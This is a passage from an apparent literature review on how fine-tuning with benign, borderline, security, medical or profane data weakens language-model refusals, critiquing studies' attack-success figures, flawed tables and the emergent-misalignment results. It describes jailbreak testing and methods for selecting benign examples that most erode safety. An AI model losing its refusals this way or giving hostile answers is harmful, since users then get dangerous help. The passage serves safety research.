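The most direct test of this view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline for their own method of finding risky examples. They used Llama Guard 3 to estimate the probability that each instruction-answer pair in Alpaca and Dolly was unsafe. They then trained separate copies of three models on the 1,000 pairs rated most likely to be unsafe and the 1,000 rated least likely. For comparison, they also trained on three random samples of 1,000 pairs and averaged the results.

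They then gave the models harmful requests from several test sets, including DirectHarm4, which covers malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that the makers of DirectHarm4 chose these four subjects because fine-tuned models are especially likely to comply with such requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

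| Model | Dataset | Before training | Most suspect 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Least suspect 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.75% | 43.75% | 36.75% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.75% | 82.50% | 37.00% | 66.75% |
| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11.00% | 40.25% | 26.25% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11.00% | 40.75% | 21.50% | 55.25% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 9.50% | 44.25% | 26.25% | 27.50% |
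| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 9.50% | 80.00% | 26.75% | 51.00% |

In every row, the most suspect entries did more damage than random ones, by 7 to 53 points, as one would expect if hidden harmful content mattered. The results for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on Alpaca fit this view best, because the least suspect entries there did less damage than random ones, raising the ASR by only 6 to 8 points.

Even on Alpaca, though, the effect is small for the amount of suspect material. If Llama Guard 3 flags about the same 0.6% that Wang and colleagues found in the cleaned version, a random 1,000 entries would contain about 6 flagged ones and the most suspect 1,000 would contain about 310. Yet the ASR of Llama 3 rose by 31 points with the most suspect entries and 24 with the random ones, despite the roughly fiftyfold difference in flagged entries. Perhaps a few harmful entries do nearly as much damage as many, or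 perhaps most of the flags were false alarms. A better control would be a random sample with its six or so flagged entries removed. If hidden borderline content does the damage, removing those entries should prevent most of the rise in ASR.

The Dolly results are much harder to reconcile with the claim that hidden borderline content does the damage. The least suspect entries raised the attack success rate of all three models from about 10% to between 51% and 67%. With Llama 3.1, they did more damage than the most suspect entries. The same was true on HarmBench, where the rates were 48.0% for the least suspect entries and 38.0% for the most suspect, but not on a third test set, HEx-PHI. Training data with a low Llama Guard 3 score can therefore still make a model less safe.

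Wang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with Llama 3.1. The model had a higher average harmfulness score after fine-tuning on the 100 selected Alpaca examples, none of which had been flagged, than after fine-tuning on the identity-role set, 5% of which had been flagged.

In the Dolly figures, however, both the most and the least suspect entries did more damage than a random sample in all three models. If damage depended only on the share of harmful entries, the random sample should fall in between. Each end of the ranking may contain similar entries that all push the model the same way, while a random sample is more varied. Or the figures for the random samples may be wrong.

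### Repeated and conflicting figures

The paper's tables give the same ASR on HEx-PHI after training on random entries from Alpaca as from Dolly for all three models (9.66% for Llama 3, 5.17% for Llama 3.1 and 9.31% for Qwen2.5). Each figure is an average over three samples, and results from two unrelated datasets are unlikely to match to two decimal places for all three models. Someone may have copied the Alpaca figures into the Dolly rows.

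The results for SEAL, which trains a separate ranking model to find risky examples, have a similar fault. In 16 of 18 cases, the ASR is identical after training on SEAL's riskiest 1,000 entries and after training on its safest 1,000. For Llama 3.1 on Dolly, for example, both are 71.75% on DirectHarm4. The error seems to predate this paper. In the SEAL figures that Li and colleagues published in 2025, the riskiest and safest entries have identical results in all 18 cases, and Zhang and colleagues' figures for the safest entries match them exactly. In another table, on filtered data, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have the same three results after training on Dolly with one of the filters.

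None of these repeats involves the Llama Guard columns, but the random samples affect how to interpret those columns. Li and colleagues ran a nearly identical experiment with random samples of 1,000, using the same models and learning rate, three passes through the data, and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Their DirectHarm4 results agree fairly well with the later ones on Alpaca but not on Dolly.

| Model | Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues | Alpaca, Li and colleagues | Dolly, Zhang and colleagues | Dolly, Li and colleagues |
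|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 36.75% | 25.00% | 37.00% | 55.25% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.25% | 22.50% | 21.50% | 54.00% |
| Qwen2.5 | 26.25% | 27.50% | 26.75% | 50.50% |

The batch sizes may have differed, since Zhang and colleagues combined two batches of eight in each update and Li and colleagues report a batch size of eight. Smaller batches tend to erode safety more, but that should have raised the Alpaca figures too. The starting models' figures also differ. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates on HarmBench of 3.5% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Llama 3.1, while Li and colleagues report the reverse, so one of the papers may have swapped the labels.

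If the 2025 figures for Dolly are right, the least suspect entries were about as damaging as random ones for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 11.5 points worse for Llama 3. That would remove most of the oddity, but it would also remove one of the results supporting the view that hidden borderline content does the damage, because Llama 3.1's rate after training on the most suspect entries, 40.75%, would be well below the random rate of 54.00%.

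It is safer to leave out the random samples and compare the most suspect entries directly with the least suspect. The most suspect did more damage in 16 of 18 comparisons across three models, two datasets and three test sets, and both exceptions were Llama 3.1 trained on Dolly. The starting rates alone are enough to show that Dolly's least suspect entries also did damage. Both findings are provisional because they come from one paper, whose tables contain visible errors and give no margins of error.

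### What else the ranking could be measuring

Sorting entries by how unsafe they look may also sort them by other properties that affect safety. Zhang and colleagues found that the Dolly entries their method rated riskiest had much longer answers than those it rated safest. The riskiest entries also included more brainstorming and open questions, while the safest were mostly classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. Li and colleagues found the same link with length using a different method. Dolly's answers average 75 tokens (words or parts of words), but the 1,000 rated riskiest for Llama 3 averaged 320 and the 1,000 rated safest averaged 14.

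Llama Guard 3 could easily produce a similar split. A question asking for advice leaves more room for unsafe content than a request to find a birthplace in a Wikipedia paragraph, and its answer is usually longer. The most suspect entries might therefore do more damage because they are long and open-ended. Neither paper gives the length or question type of the entries that Llama Guard 3 rated most and least suspect, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference these traits explain. A fair test would pair each suspect entry with an unsuspicious one of the same length and type.

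The bottom of the ranking may mean very little. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 tends to classify with near-total confidence. The order among entries it rates safe therefore depends on tiny differences in probability. Dolly does contain 1,000 entries that are safe to train on. Zhang and colleagues' method found a set that reduced Llama 3's ASR on DirectHarm4 to 2.0%, compared with 66.75% for the set that Llama Guard 3 rated safest.

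Another problem is that Llama Guard 3 both ranked the training data and classified the models' responses as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags some kind of text, such as specialised medical or financial advice, a model trained on that text could write more of it and have more of its responses flagged. This would exaggerate the damage done by the entries ranked most suspect. The extra harm may well be real, but a different judge would have to confirm it.

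### A content filter on a larger dataset

If hidden harmful content causes most of the erosion, removing the examples that look worst should help a great deal. Reddy and colleagues tried this on Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 examples. They used Qwen 3 8B to score every example for safety against detailed criteria, which covered both openly harmful statements and mildly unsafe material, such as financial advice without a disclaimer. They removed the worst-scoring 20%, trained four small models on the rest, and then attacked those models with harmful requests followed by a string of characters optimised to make the models comply.

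The filter made little difference. The ASR went from 47.7% to 47.3% for a Qwen model, from 38.0% to 39.0% for a small Llama model and from 48.3% to 46.3% for Olmo, an open model. It fell from 11.7% to 8.7% for the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but removing a random 20% of the data instead lowered it to 9.7%, and the one-point difference could be due to chance. Llama Guard 2 had flagged only 2.6% of Tulu 3, so a 20% cut should have removed most of any harmful content that a classifier or judge could recognise.

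The result is less damaging to the view than it looks, because the filter also removed examples that teach a model to refuse. The judge discarded 33% of WildJailbreak and 44% of WildGuardMix, two safety-training collections in Tulu 3 that are full of harmful requests. Losing those refusals could have cancelled out the benefit of losing harmful answers. But a filter that chose examples by their effect on the model's weights removed similar shares of both and still lowered the ASR of all four models. Reddy and colleagues give no figures from before training, so their results show which dataset left a model safer but not how much each one reduced its safety.

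### Whether the damage follows the subject matter

If borderline content is the cause, safety should decline most in the categories of harm that a dataset touches on, and datasets on different subjects should weaken safety in different categories.

Qi and colleagues found uneven damage across their eleven categories of harm, with malware, economic harm, fraud and deception, and political campaigning consistently more vulnerable than the others. But the pattern was much the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and for every benign dataset they tried. Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct have very different origins, so it would be surprising if all three contained the same borderline material. LLaVA-Instruct, which is built around questions about photographs, seems especially unlikely to contain material about malware.

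Qi and colleagues suspected that the cause lay in the models instead. Safety training might have covered some categories more thoroughly than others, or the pretraining text might have been uneven. They tested neither explanation, but either would account for a pattern that stays the same when the dataset changes.

Li and colleagues later found a partly similar pattern in newer models. They trained Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on the 1,000 Alpaca entries that their method rated as riskiest. Compliance rose markedly for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but not significantly for physical harm or illegal activities. Their method selects entries that resemble a set of harmful examples, but that set also included physical harm and illegal activities, so its contents do not obviously explain the difference. They describe the vulnerable categories as ones that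 involve generating harmful content. Phishing emails and campaign messages are short texts written on request, and many innocuous Alpaca entries also ask for short texts. The damage may therefore depend more on the kind of task than on the subject.

Defenders of the hidden-content explanation can reply that the effects of harmful training spread across topics. After training on ten harmful examples, the models in the 2023 study complied with many kinds of requests that were not in those examples. A few entries about fraud could therefore weaken refusal on every topic, most of all where it was already weak. Every dataset would then produce the same pattern, whatever the topic of its harmful entries. The category results count against the idea that borderline entries weaken refusal only for similar requests, but they cannot rule out this broader effect. Testing for it requires datasets that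 differ in how much sensitive material they contain and in little else.

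## What happens after training on medical, chemical, security or crude material

Datasets full of sensitive material offer a rough version of such a test. If a few borderline entries in Alpaca can weaken refusal, hundreds or thousands of entries about malware or medicine should weaken it much more. Ordinary data can also erode safety, so a fair test has to train the same model on a similar amount of innocuous data. Few of the available experiments do this. Some experiments count the harmful requests that a model answers, while others measure the politeness of its replies, its factual errors or the quality of its code.

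### Security and legal data compared with Alpaca

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately on six datasets. The security set has 476 entries based on threat reports. The one entry that the paper prints pairs a question about a piece of Android malware with advice about anti-malware software. The legal set has 500 entries about court cases, and the engineering set has 1,131 about electrical engineering. Alpaca served as the benign baseline. The last two datasets, LLM-LAT and Circuit Breaking, each hold about 5,000 openly harmful requests with compliant answers.

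The researchers tested each model on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench in plain form. They also tested it on 80 HarmBench requests using three automated jailbreaks, which search for wording that gets a model to comply.

| Training data | Examples | ASR, plain requests | ASR, average of three jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 17.00% | 18.8% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 17.50% | 20.4% |
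| Engineering | 1,131 | 17.00% | 20.0% |
| Legal | 500 | 17.50% | 21.7% |
| Security | 476 | 17.75% | 21.7% |
| LLM-LAT (harmful) | 4,948 | 57.00% | 42.5% |
| Circuit Breaking (harmful) | 4,994 | 62.25% | 61.7% |

Pandey and colleagues report that the legal and security data made the model more vulnerable, but the effect is tiny. Of 240 attempts (three attacks on each of 80 requests), 45 succeeded against the original model, 49 after training on Alpaca, and 52 after training on either the legal or the security data. The model trained on security data answered 71 of the 400 plain requests, one more than the model trained on Alpaca.

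Random variation could easily produce gaps of this size. The researchers also ran a fourth attack, which alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, and repeated it every 50 updates during training. Its success rate against the security model started at 62.5% and then varied between 57.5% and 70.0%, with no clear trend. Results from two other models were no stronger evidence that the security data had a special effect. With one of the jailbreaks, the ASR for Qwen 2.5 7B was 24.0% after training on Alpaca and 23.5% after training on the security data, and for Falcon 7B it was 22.0% and 22.5%.

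The legal set, which is about as small as the security set, raised the jailbreak ASR by exactly as much, even though questions about court judgments are rarely close to anything a model refuses.

The security data matched Alpaca with less than a hundredth as many examples, which could be a reason to suspect it. But the amount of training did not grow in proportion to dataset size, because the researchers stopped each run when the training loss, the error that fine-tuning tries to reduce, fell to 1.3. Their measurements during training go up to 500 updates of two examples each, by which point a model would have seen 1,000 Alpaca entries, or each security entry about twice.

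A stronger objection is that the training was too gentle to reveal much. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Alpaca raised the ASR on plain requests by only half a point. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 random Alpaca entries raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 by 15 points, though on a different test set. The security data might therefore also raise the ASR more under harsher training.

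### Results by subject, including chemicals

Pandey and colleagues also report jailbreak results for five kinds of request. Converting their percentages back into numbers of successful attacks shows that each difference is based on few responses.

| Training data | Drugs and chemicals (of 36) | Cybercrime (of 48) | Copyright (of 63) | Manipulation (of 51) | Other crime (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
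| None | 5 | 20 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 7 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Engineering | 5 | 22 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| Legal | 5 | 22 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Security | 4 | 24 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| LLM-LAT (harmful) | 6 | 33 | 11 | 30 | 22 |
| Circuit Breaking (harmful) | 18 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 30 |

Borderline entries may weaken refusal mainly on their own subject, but the effect of the security data is too small to establish this. It raised the cybercrime count by four responses, from 20 to 24. That was the highest count among the ordinary datasets, but engineering and legal data both raised it to 22. The security data also had an equally large effect on copyright requests, most of which ask for song lyrics or passages from novels.

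None of the six datasets is about chemistry, so the first column shows only how training on other subjects affects requests for drugs and chemical weapons. The ordinary datasets made almost no difference. Surprisingly, neither did LLM-LAT, which the paper describes as covering subjects such as financial fraud and crime. It raised successful attacks from 1 to 22 in the "other crime" category, but only from 5 to 6 for chemicals. The effects of harmful training can therefore spread unevenly, which counts against the idea that a few bad entries on any subject would weaken refusal everywhere.

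A low score on chemical requests could also mean that the model doesn't know enough to answer them. A model that no longer refuses may still give an answer too vague or mistaken for the judge to count as harmful. Training on Circuit Breaking, whose answers average 374 tokens compared with 123 for LLM-LAT, raised the number of successful attacks on chemical requests to 18. The longer answers may have taught the model to give more detail, or they may have weakened refusal more thoroughly, but the counts alone are not enough to determine which.

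Other tests make it unlikely that any of the models became more dangerous by learning new facts. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The original model answered 56.13% correctly, the security model 56.05% and the Circuit Breaking model 55.83%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also stayed within about 1.5 points of the original. Fine-tuning on Circuit Breaking more than tripled the ASR without raising the WMDP score, while fine-tuning on the security data changed neither very much.

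### Dataset features that tracked vulnerability

Pandey and colleagues next measured how properties of the six datasets correlated with ASR. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings agree. ASR tended to be higher for datasets with longer answers (0.71), more toxic prompts (0.71), more toxic answers (0.70) and more varied wording in the prompts (0.61). It tended to be lower for datasets with more varied wording in the answers (−0.71) and more positive prompts (−0.66). The toxicity scores came from a classifier trained to recognise abusive language.

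The p-values for these correlations, about 0.001 to 0.007, are consistent with a sample of 18 (six datasets times three attacks). Although the attacks are separate measurements, each dataset has only one average answer length and one average toxicity. With six independent points, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value of about 0.11, which would not normally count as significant.

The two harmful datasets also dominate the pattern. Leaving them out reverses some of it.

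| Dataset | Average answer length (tokens) | Average prompt toxicity | Average answer toxicity | Average jailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 65.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 56.4 | 0.0016 | 0.0044 | 20.4% |
| Legal | 45.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 21.7% |
| LLM-LAT (harmful) | 123 | 0.0292 | 0.0162 | 42.5% |
| Circuit Breaking (harmful) | 374 | 0.0328 | 0.0203 | 61.7% |

Among the engineering, Alpaca and legal sets, shorter answers went with a higher attack success rate (ASR). Alpaca had the most toxic prompts and answers of the three, but the legal set led to a slightly higher ASR. These differences don't support the idea that a little toxicity makes an ordinary dataset risky, though they are too small to support the opposite conclusion. Variety of wording adds little independent evidence, because longer texts repeat more words, so a dataset with long answers tends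 to score low on variety whatever its subject.

The paper also presents toxicity as a cause. It uses mediation analysis, which splits a feature's estimated effect into a part that passes through an intermediate change and a part that does not. The intermediate change here is how far the model's internal representations moved during training. For prompt toxicity, 0.82 of an estimated total effect of 0.88 passed through it. For answer toxicity, the paper emphasises a direct effect of 0.84, but the p-value is 0.59, so the data are compatible with no direct effect.

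The method can identify a cause only if nothing else that affects safety varies with toxicity. Of these six datasets, the most toxic are also the ones that teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Separating the two would require changing a dataset's wording while keeping the substance of its requests and answers.

### Training on descriptions of cyberattacks

CyberLLMInstruct is a much larger security dataset, with 54,928 pairs of instructions and answers. Its makers call it "pseudo-malicious" because the entries describe attacks, sometimes as steps or pseudo-code, but include no working harmful code. About 35% of the dataset concerns malware and 25% phishing and other social engineering. Smaller shares cover attacks on networks, passwords and undisclosed software flaws.

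The first study of this dataset tested mainly for refusal and harmfulness, and found that models became less safe after training on it. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025), in *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, repeated the experiment with a different test. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and an 8B version of DeepSeek R1 for three epochs. They tested the models with garak, an open-source tool from Nvidia that runs fixed sets of attacks and reports the share that a model fails to withstand. Its 14,395 test cases fell into seven categories from a standard list of security risks. The table shows Mistral's average failure rates over five runs, including results for a second version of the training data with added safety warnings.

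| Category | What some of the tests involve | Before | Original data | Reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Jailbreaks, hidden or encoded instructions | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Sensitive information | Reproducing text from books and newspapers | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Data and model poisoning | Toxic replies, requests for malware | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Improper output | Requests for malicious help, slurs | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
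| Excessive agency | Repeating injected code | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | Prime numbers, simple route puzzles | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| Misinformation | False claims, invented software packages | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models gave similar results. Across all four, training on the original data raised failure rates by 40 to 64 percentage points in every category. The paper's text reports the worst prompt injection result as 77.5%, for DeepSeek R1, but its table lists that result as 72.0% and gives 77.5% for misinformation. This discrepancy does not change the overall pattern.

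It is harder to say how much of this is loss of refusal. Some of the tests ask for malware or other malicious help, but the misinformation and embedding categories, which make up over a third of the test cases, mostly check for mistakes. A model can fail them by giving a wrong answer about a prime number or inventing a software package. ElZemity and colleagues say that the fine-tuned models performed better at their specialist tasks, as the first study had shown, but the models could still have become less accurate at other things. There is indirect evidence that they refused less. The complete set of tests took Mistral 112 minutes after training, up from 69 before, and the researchers attribute the extra time to full answers in place of quick refusals. The model could also have become more verbose.

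ElZemity and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of innocuous data, so they cannot say how much of the damage came from the subject matter. They also trained fairly aggressively, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, four times that of Pandey and colleagues, and about 10,300 updates (three passes through the data, with 16 examples per update). Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone more than doubled the harm from training on Alpaca. Training on 55,000 innocuous examples, such as cookery questions, might therefore have done considerable damage under the same conditions.

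CyberLLMInstruct is also a doubtful example of borderline data. When ElZemity and colleagues looked for a model to rewrite its entries, many commercial models repeatedly refused to process them, which puts the material beyond those models' refusal boundaries. By contrast, the answer to Alpaca's question about the difference between a virus and a worm gives an attacker very little. The CyberLLMInstruct results fit better with the finding that harmful data weakens safety than with the claim that ordinary security questions do.

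DeepSeek-R1 reworded every entry in the dataset to add warnings about misuse, a statement of legal limits and some explanation of how the information helps defenders, while keeping the technical content. After training on this version, the four models failed fewer tests than before in six of the seven categories, but all did slightly worse on misinformation. Both versions cover the same attacks, so the subject alone cannot explain why the original raised failure rates and the reworded version lowered most of them.

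This does not show that the technical content is harmless. Nearly 55,000 answers with explicit warnings are extensive safety training, which could outweigh any effect of the attack descriptions. The rewriting also put the data into another model's prose and probably changed its length. The results for prime numbers and route puzzles suggest that the effect went beyond refusal, since warnings about computer crime do not teach arithmetic. The reworded data may have made the models more hesitant in general. To test whether the subject matter has an effect of its own, a study could train models on technical and innocuous answers, each with and without the same warnings.

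### Medical models

Medical data is less likely to cause damage, because aligned models already answer many health questions. Still, *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024), a study of the risks of language models in medicine, warned that some medical models may lack the safety alignment of general ones, and called for research into why.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models, based on Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with general models from the same families. Each model controlled a robot in a simulated hospital room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or put a patient's records on a television screen. The violation rate is the share of responses that GPT-5.4 judged to break at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical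 ethics.

The medical models' violation rate was on average 3.4 percentage points lower than that of their general counterparts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45). Seven of the 14 medical models were safer. UltraMedical's models had lower rates, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. Google's MedGemma had a higher rate than its counterpart at 4 billion parameters and a lower one at 27 billion.

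If large amounts of medical text reliably weakened safety, most of the 14 should have been worse. But the general models already did poorly on the test, which left limited room for a decline. The Llama family's 17 models averaged a violation rate of 80.7%, and all exceeded 60%. The paired models may also differ in more than medical content, since each developer has its own training recipe and some may have added safety examples. No model in the comparison received an equal amount of innocuous training. The study therefore shows that medical specialisation has no consistent effect in practice, but not that medical text itself has no effect.

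The violation rate is also an imperfect measure of refusal. Nakao and Takemoto tested the 17 least safe models with a short reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly. The smaller MedGemma then refused 96.3% of a matching set of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, but each of the 17 models still broke the ethical principles in at least 71.9% of the harmful cases. A model can refuse nearly all harmless instructions and still do badly on harmful ones, so a change in the violation rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become more willing to help with everything.

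### Bad advice

Fine-tuning a model on incorrect professional advice can lead it to give harmful or hostile responses to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on deliberately incorrect answers in any one of these subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths or science.

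The effect was about the same size for every subject, and larger than the effect of code with hidden security flaws, which had produced the first known case. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

A medical dataset and a car-maintenance dataset, both full of errors, had similar effects, so the quality of the answers seems to matter much more here than the sensitivity of the subject. If a model behaves badly after training on a health dataset, a researcher needs to check whether the answers were correct before blaming the subject. A filter for dangerous topics could remove sound advice about drug doses and leave in a wrong answer about brakes.

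The experiment measured misaligned responses to general questions, which is a different outcome from answering requests the model used to refuse. It also used data in which every answer was deliberately wrong. The finding gives little indication of what a few honest mistakes in Alpaca or Dolly would do.

### Profanity and toxic text

Training on crude material tests another possibility, that a model that learns to drop its usual politeness also becomes less cautious. The LessWrong forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an attempt to change a dataset's style without changing its content. The experimenter first considered sexually explicit material, but many candidate models did not refuse it consistently. Swearing worked better because the models avoided it unless someone asked for it directly.

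The experimenter had one model describe subjects taken from random Wikipedia article titles, and a second model rewrite the descriptions with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then checked the results and discarded any that had become hostile or inaccurate, which left about 2,000. The experimenter trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the profane versions and another on the original descriptions, then asked both open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for.

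The profane model became rude, less coherent and more opinionated. Some of its answers proposed radical economic policies or expressed a wish for a physical body. Very few of its answers were malicious. The experimenter read the 75 responses that an automated judge had rated worst and found two that were selfish without being malicious. The post gives the number of clearly malicious ones as "1075", probably a garbled "10 of 75". The model trained on the clean text produced none.

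The automated judge overstated the damage because it gave low scores to harmless responses that contained swearing. This continued to some extent after the experimenter changed the judge and told it to ignore tone. A study that relies on such a judge could report a loss of safety when a model has only become ruder. The experiment did not test refusal, so it is unknown whether the profane model would have answered harmful requests more often.

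The comparison with clean text is the best feature of the experiment, but the two datasets differed in more than swearing. The clean set was somewhat larger because it kept the original answers whose profane rewrites failed the checks. More importantly, the clean answers came from the model being studied. Training a model on its own answers changes it very little, while training it on the profane versions required a large change. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from how unfamiliar the answers were. A third dataset in an inoffensive but unusual style, such as rhyming verse, would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of profanity.

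Emergent misalignment may not require crude language in the training data. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post about fine-tuning on 250 lines of scatological text, cites a 2025 finding by Anders Woodruff that training on aesthetic preferences alone can produce it. Preferences about art or music are hard to call borderline because they contain no dangerous information or vulgarity.

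An experiment with toxic text matched its two datasets more closely. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI programming tools, compares a "hazard" dataset with a benign one. Each had 2,000 examples, with 143,816 tokens in the hazard dataset and 145,126 in the benign one. The study tested whether Llama-3.1-8B wrote worse code after training, using Bandit to scan for security flaws and Pylint to check for programming errors and poor style.

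| Training | Bandit rate | Pylint rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19% | 13.22% |
| Benign data, 1 epoch | 1.20% | 13.71% |
| Hazard data, 1 epoch | 0.95% | 17.49% |
| Benign data, 8 epochs | 2.68% | 12.84% |
| Hazard data, 8 epochs | 2.74% | 17.58% |

The amount of training affected security flaws far more than the toxicity of the text did, although the paper concludes that toxic content accelerates the growth of vulnerabilities. The Pylint rates differ by about four points between the two datasets, but the Bandit rates, which bear more directly on security, are almost the same after eight epochs. The eight-epoch runs also used a higher learning rate and trained more of the added weights, and under those settings the Bandit rate more than doubled even with benign data.

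## The case that format matters more than topic

The experiments on security, medical and crude text gave little evidence that sensitive subjects do more damage than ordinary ones under the same training. The format of an answer, such as a numbered list, a calculation or a paragraph of prose, may matter more. This view began in 2024 with He and colleagues, who searched Alpaca and Dolly for the examples that most weaken refusal and found that many were lists or arithmetic.

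### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

He et al. wanted to predict, before any fine-tuning, which benign examples would make a model more willing to give harmful answers. They took ten requests for help with illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and several safe ones. The safe answers included stock refusals and more varied explanations of why the model would not help. They then estimated whether training on each Alpaca or Dolly example would push the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones.

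The estimate relies on gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, showing how the model's error on that example would change if the weight increased slightly. Training lowers the error by moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose that *z* is a benign example and *z′* a harmful one. A step of size η on *z* changes the weights from θ to θ′ and reduces the error ℓ on *z′* by approximately

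$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\;\approx\;\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, training the model to answer a question about brewing tea also makes the harmful answer slightly more likely.

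Raw gradients favoured short answers, so the researchers scaled them first. They then averaged the gradients of the harmful answers and, separately, those of the safe answers, and gave each benign example the score

$$\text{score}(z)=\langle g(z),\,\bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle-\langle g(z),\,\bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

where *g*(*z*) is the example's own scaled gradient and the barred terms are the two averages. An example scores highly if training on it should make harmful answers more likely relative to refusals. If it would help both equally, it scores zero. The calculation covers only the first ten tokens of each answer, because a model's opening words usually show whether it is refusing.

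Subtracting the second term was essential. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by similarity to the harmful answers alone, the 100 highest-ranked examples led to an ASR of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-ranked to 47.9%, the reverse of what they expected. When they also subtracted similarity to the refusals, the figures were 53.3% and 17.5%. A harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share a language and a topic, and the subtraction may remove the effects of both features.

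The researchers also tried a method they call representation matching, which needs less compute. It compares the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, at the last token of each answer, and selects the benign examples whose activations are most similar to those of the harmful examples. It uses neither gradients nor refusals.

### Results on Llama 2

He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples at a time, with five passes through the data in batches of 20. They repeated each experiment five times and tested the model on AdvBench. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR), as scored by the judge model.

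| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples selected by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 examples selected by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model's rate was 0%, and training on 100 openly harmful examples raised it to 65.8%. The selected Alpaca examples therefore did about as much damage as examples written to be harmful, even though Llama Guard later flagged none of the selected examples. They also did more damage in 25 updates than the full Alpaca dataset did in about 400, though the longer run used larger batches and went through the data only once.

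Gradient selection was more reliable than representation selection across datasets, but its results on Dolly varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Representation selection failed on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The examples it ranked as most harmful produced an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for those it ranked as least harmful.

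### What the selected examples looked like

The Alpaca examples ranked highest by the representation method were all lists or bullet points. Typical instructions were to give four tips on saving money or five ways to motivate yourself. Of the 100 examples selected by the gradient method, 45 were requests for a list, and many others were requests for a process with several steps or a choice of several items. About half of the top Dolly answers began as lists, including one on how to brew tea.

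When the researchers replaced the ten illegal-activity requests with ten involving hate speech, 32 of the 100 Alpaca examples selected were maths problems, such as adding 2 and 6, or unit conversions. Fine-tuning on this set did less damage than fine-tuning on the first, with an attack success rate of 40.2%.

Very little of this is borderline. The closest the paper's printed examples come to a sensitive subject is a request for three popular but untrue beliefs about men, and the answer is a list of stereotypes labelled as false.

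The reference answers may partly explain why lists were selected so often. A harmful answer about an illegal activity is likely to be a series of steps, so a search for similar examples could easily find other series of steps. That would explain why lists were selected, but not the damage they did.

### Testing format directly

To check whether format itself was responsible, He and colleagues chose Alpaca examples by their format instead of their score. They used phrases in the instructions, such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate", to find list and maths examples, and picked 100 of each at random. They also rewrote the answers to randomly chosen examples as lists.

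| 100 Alpaca examples | ASR | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Random lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Random maths | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| Random, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

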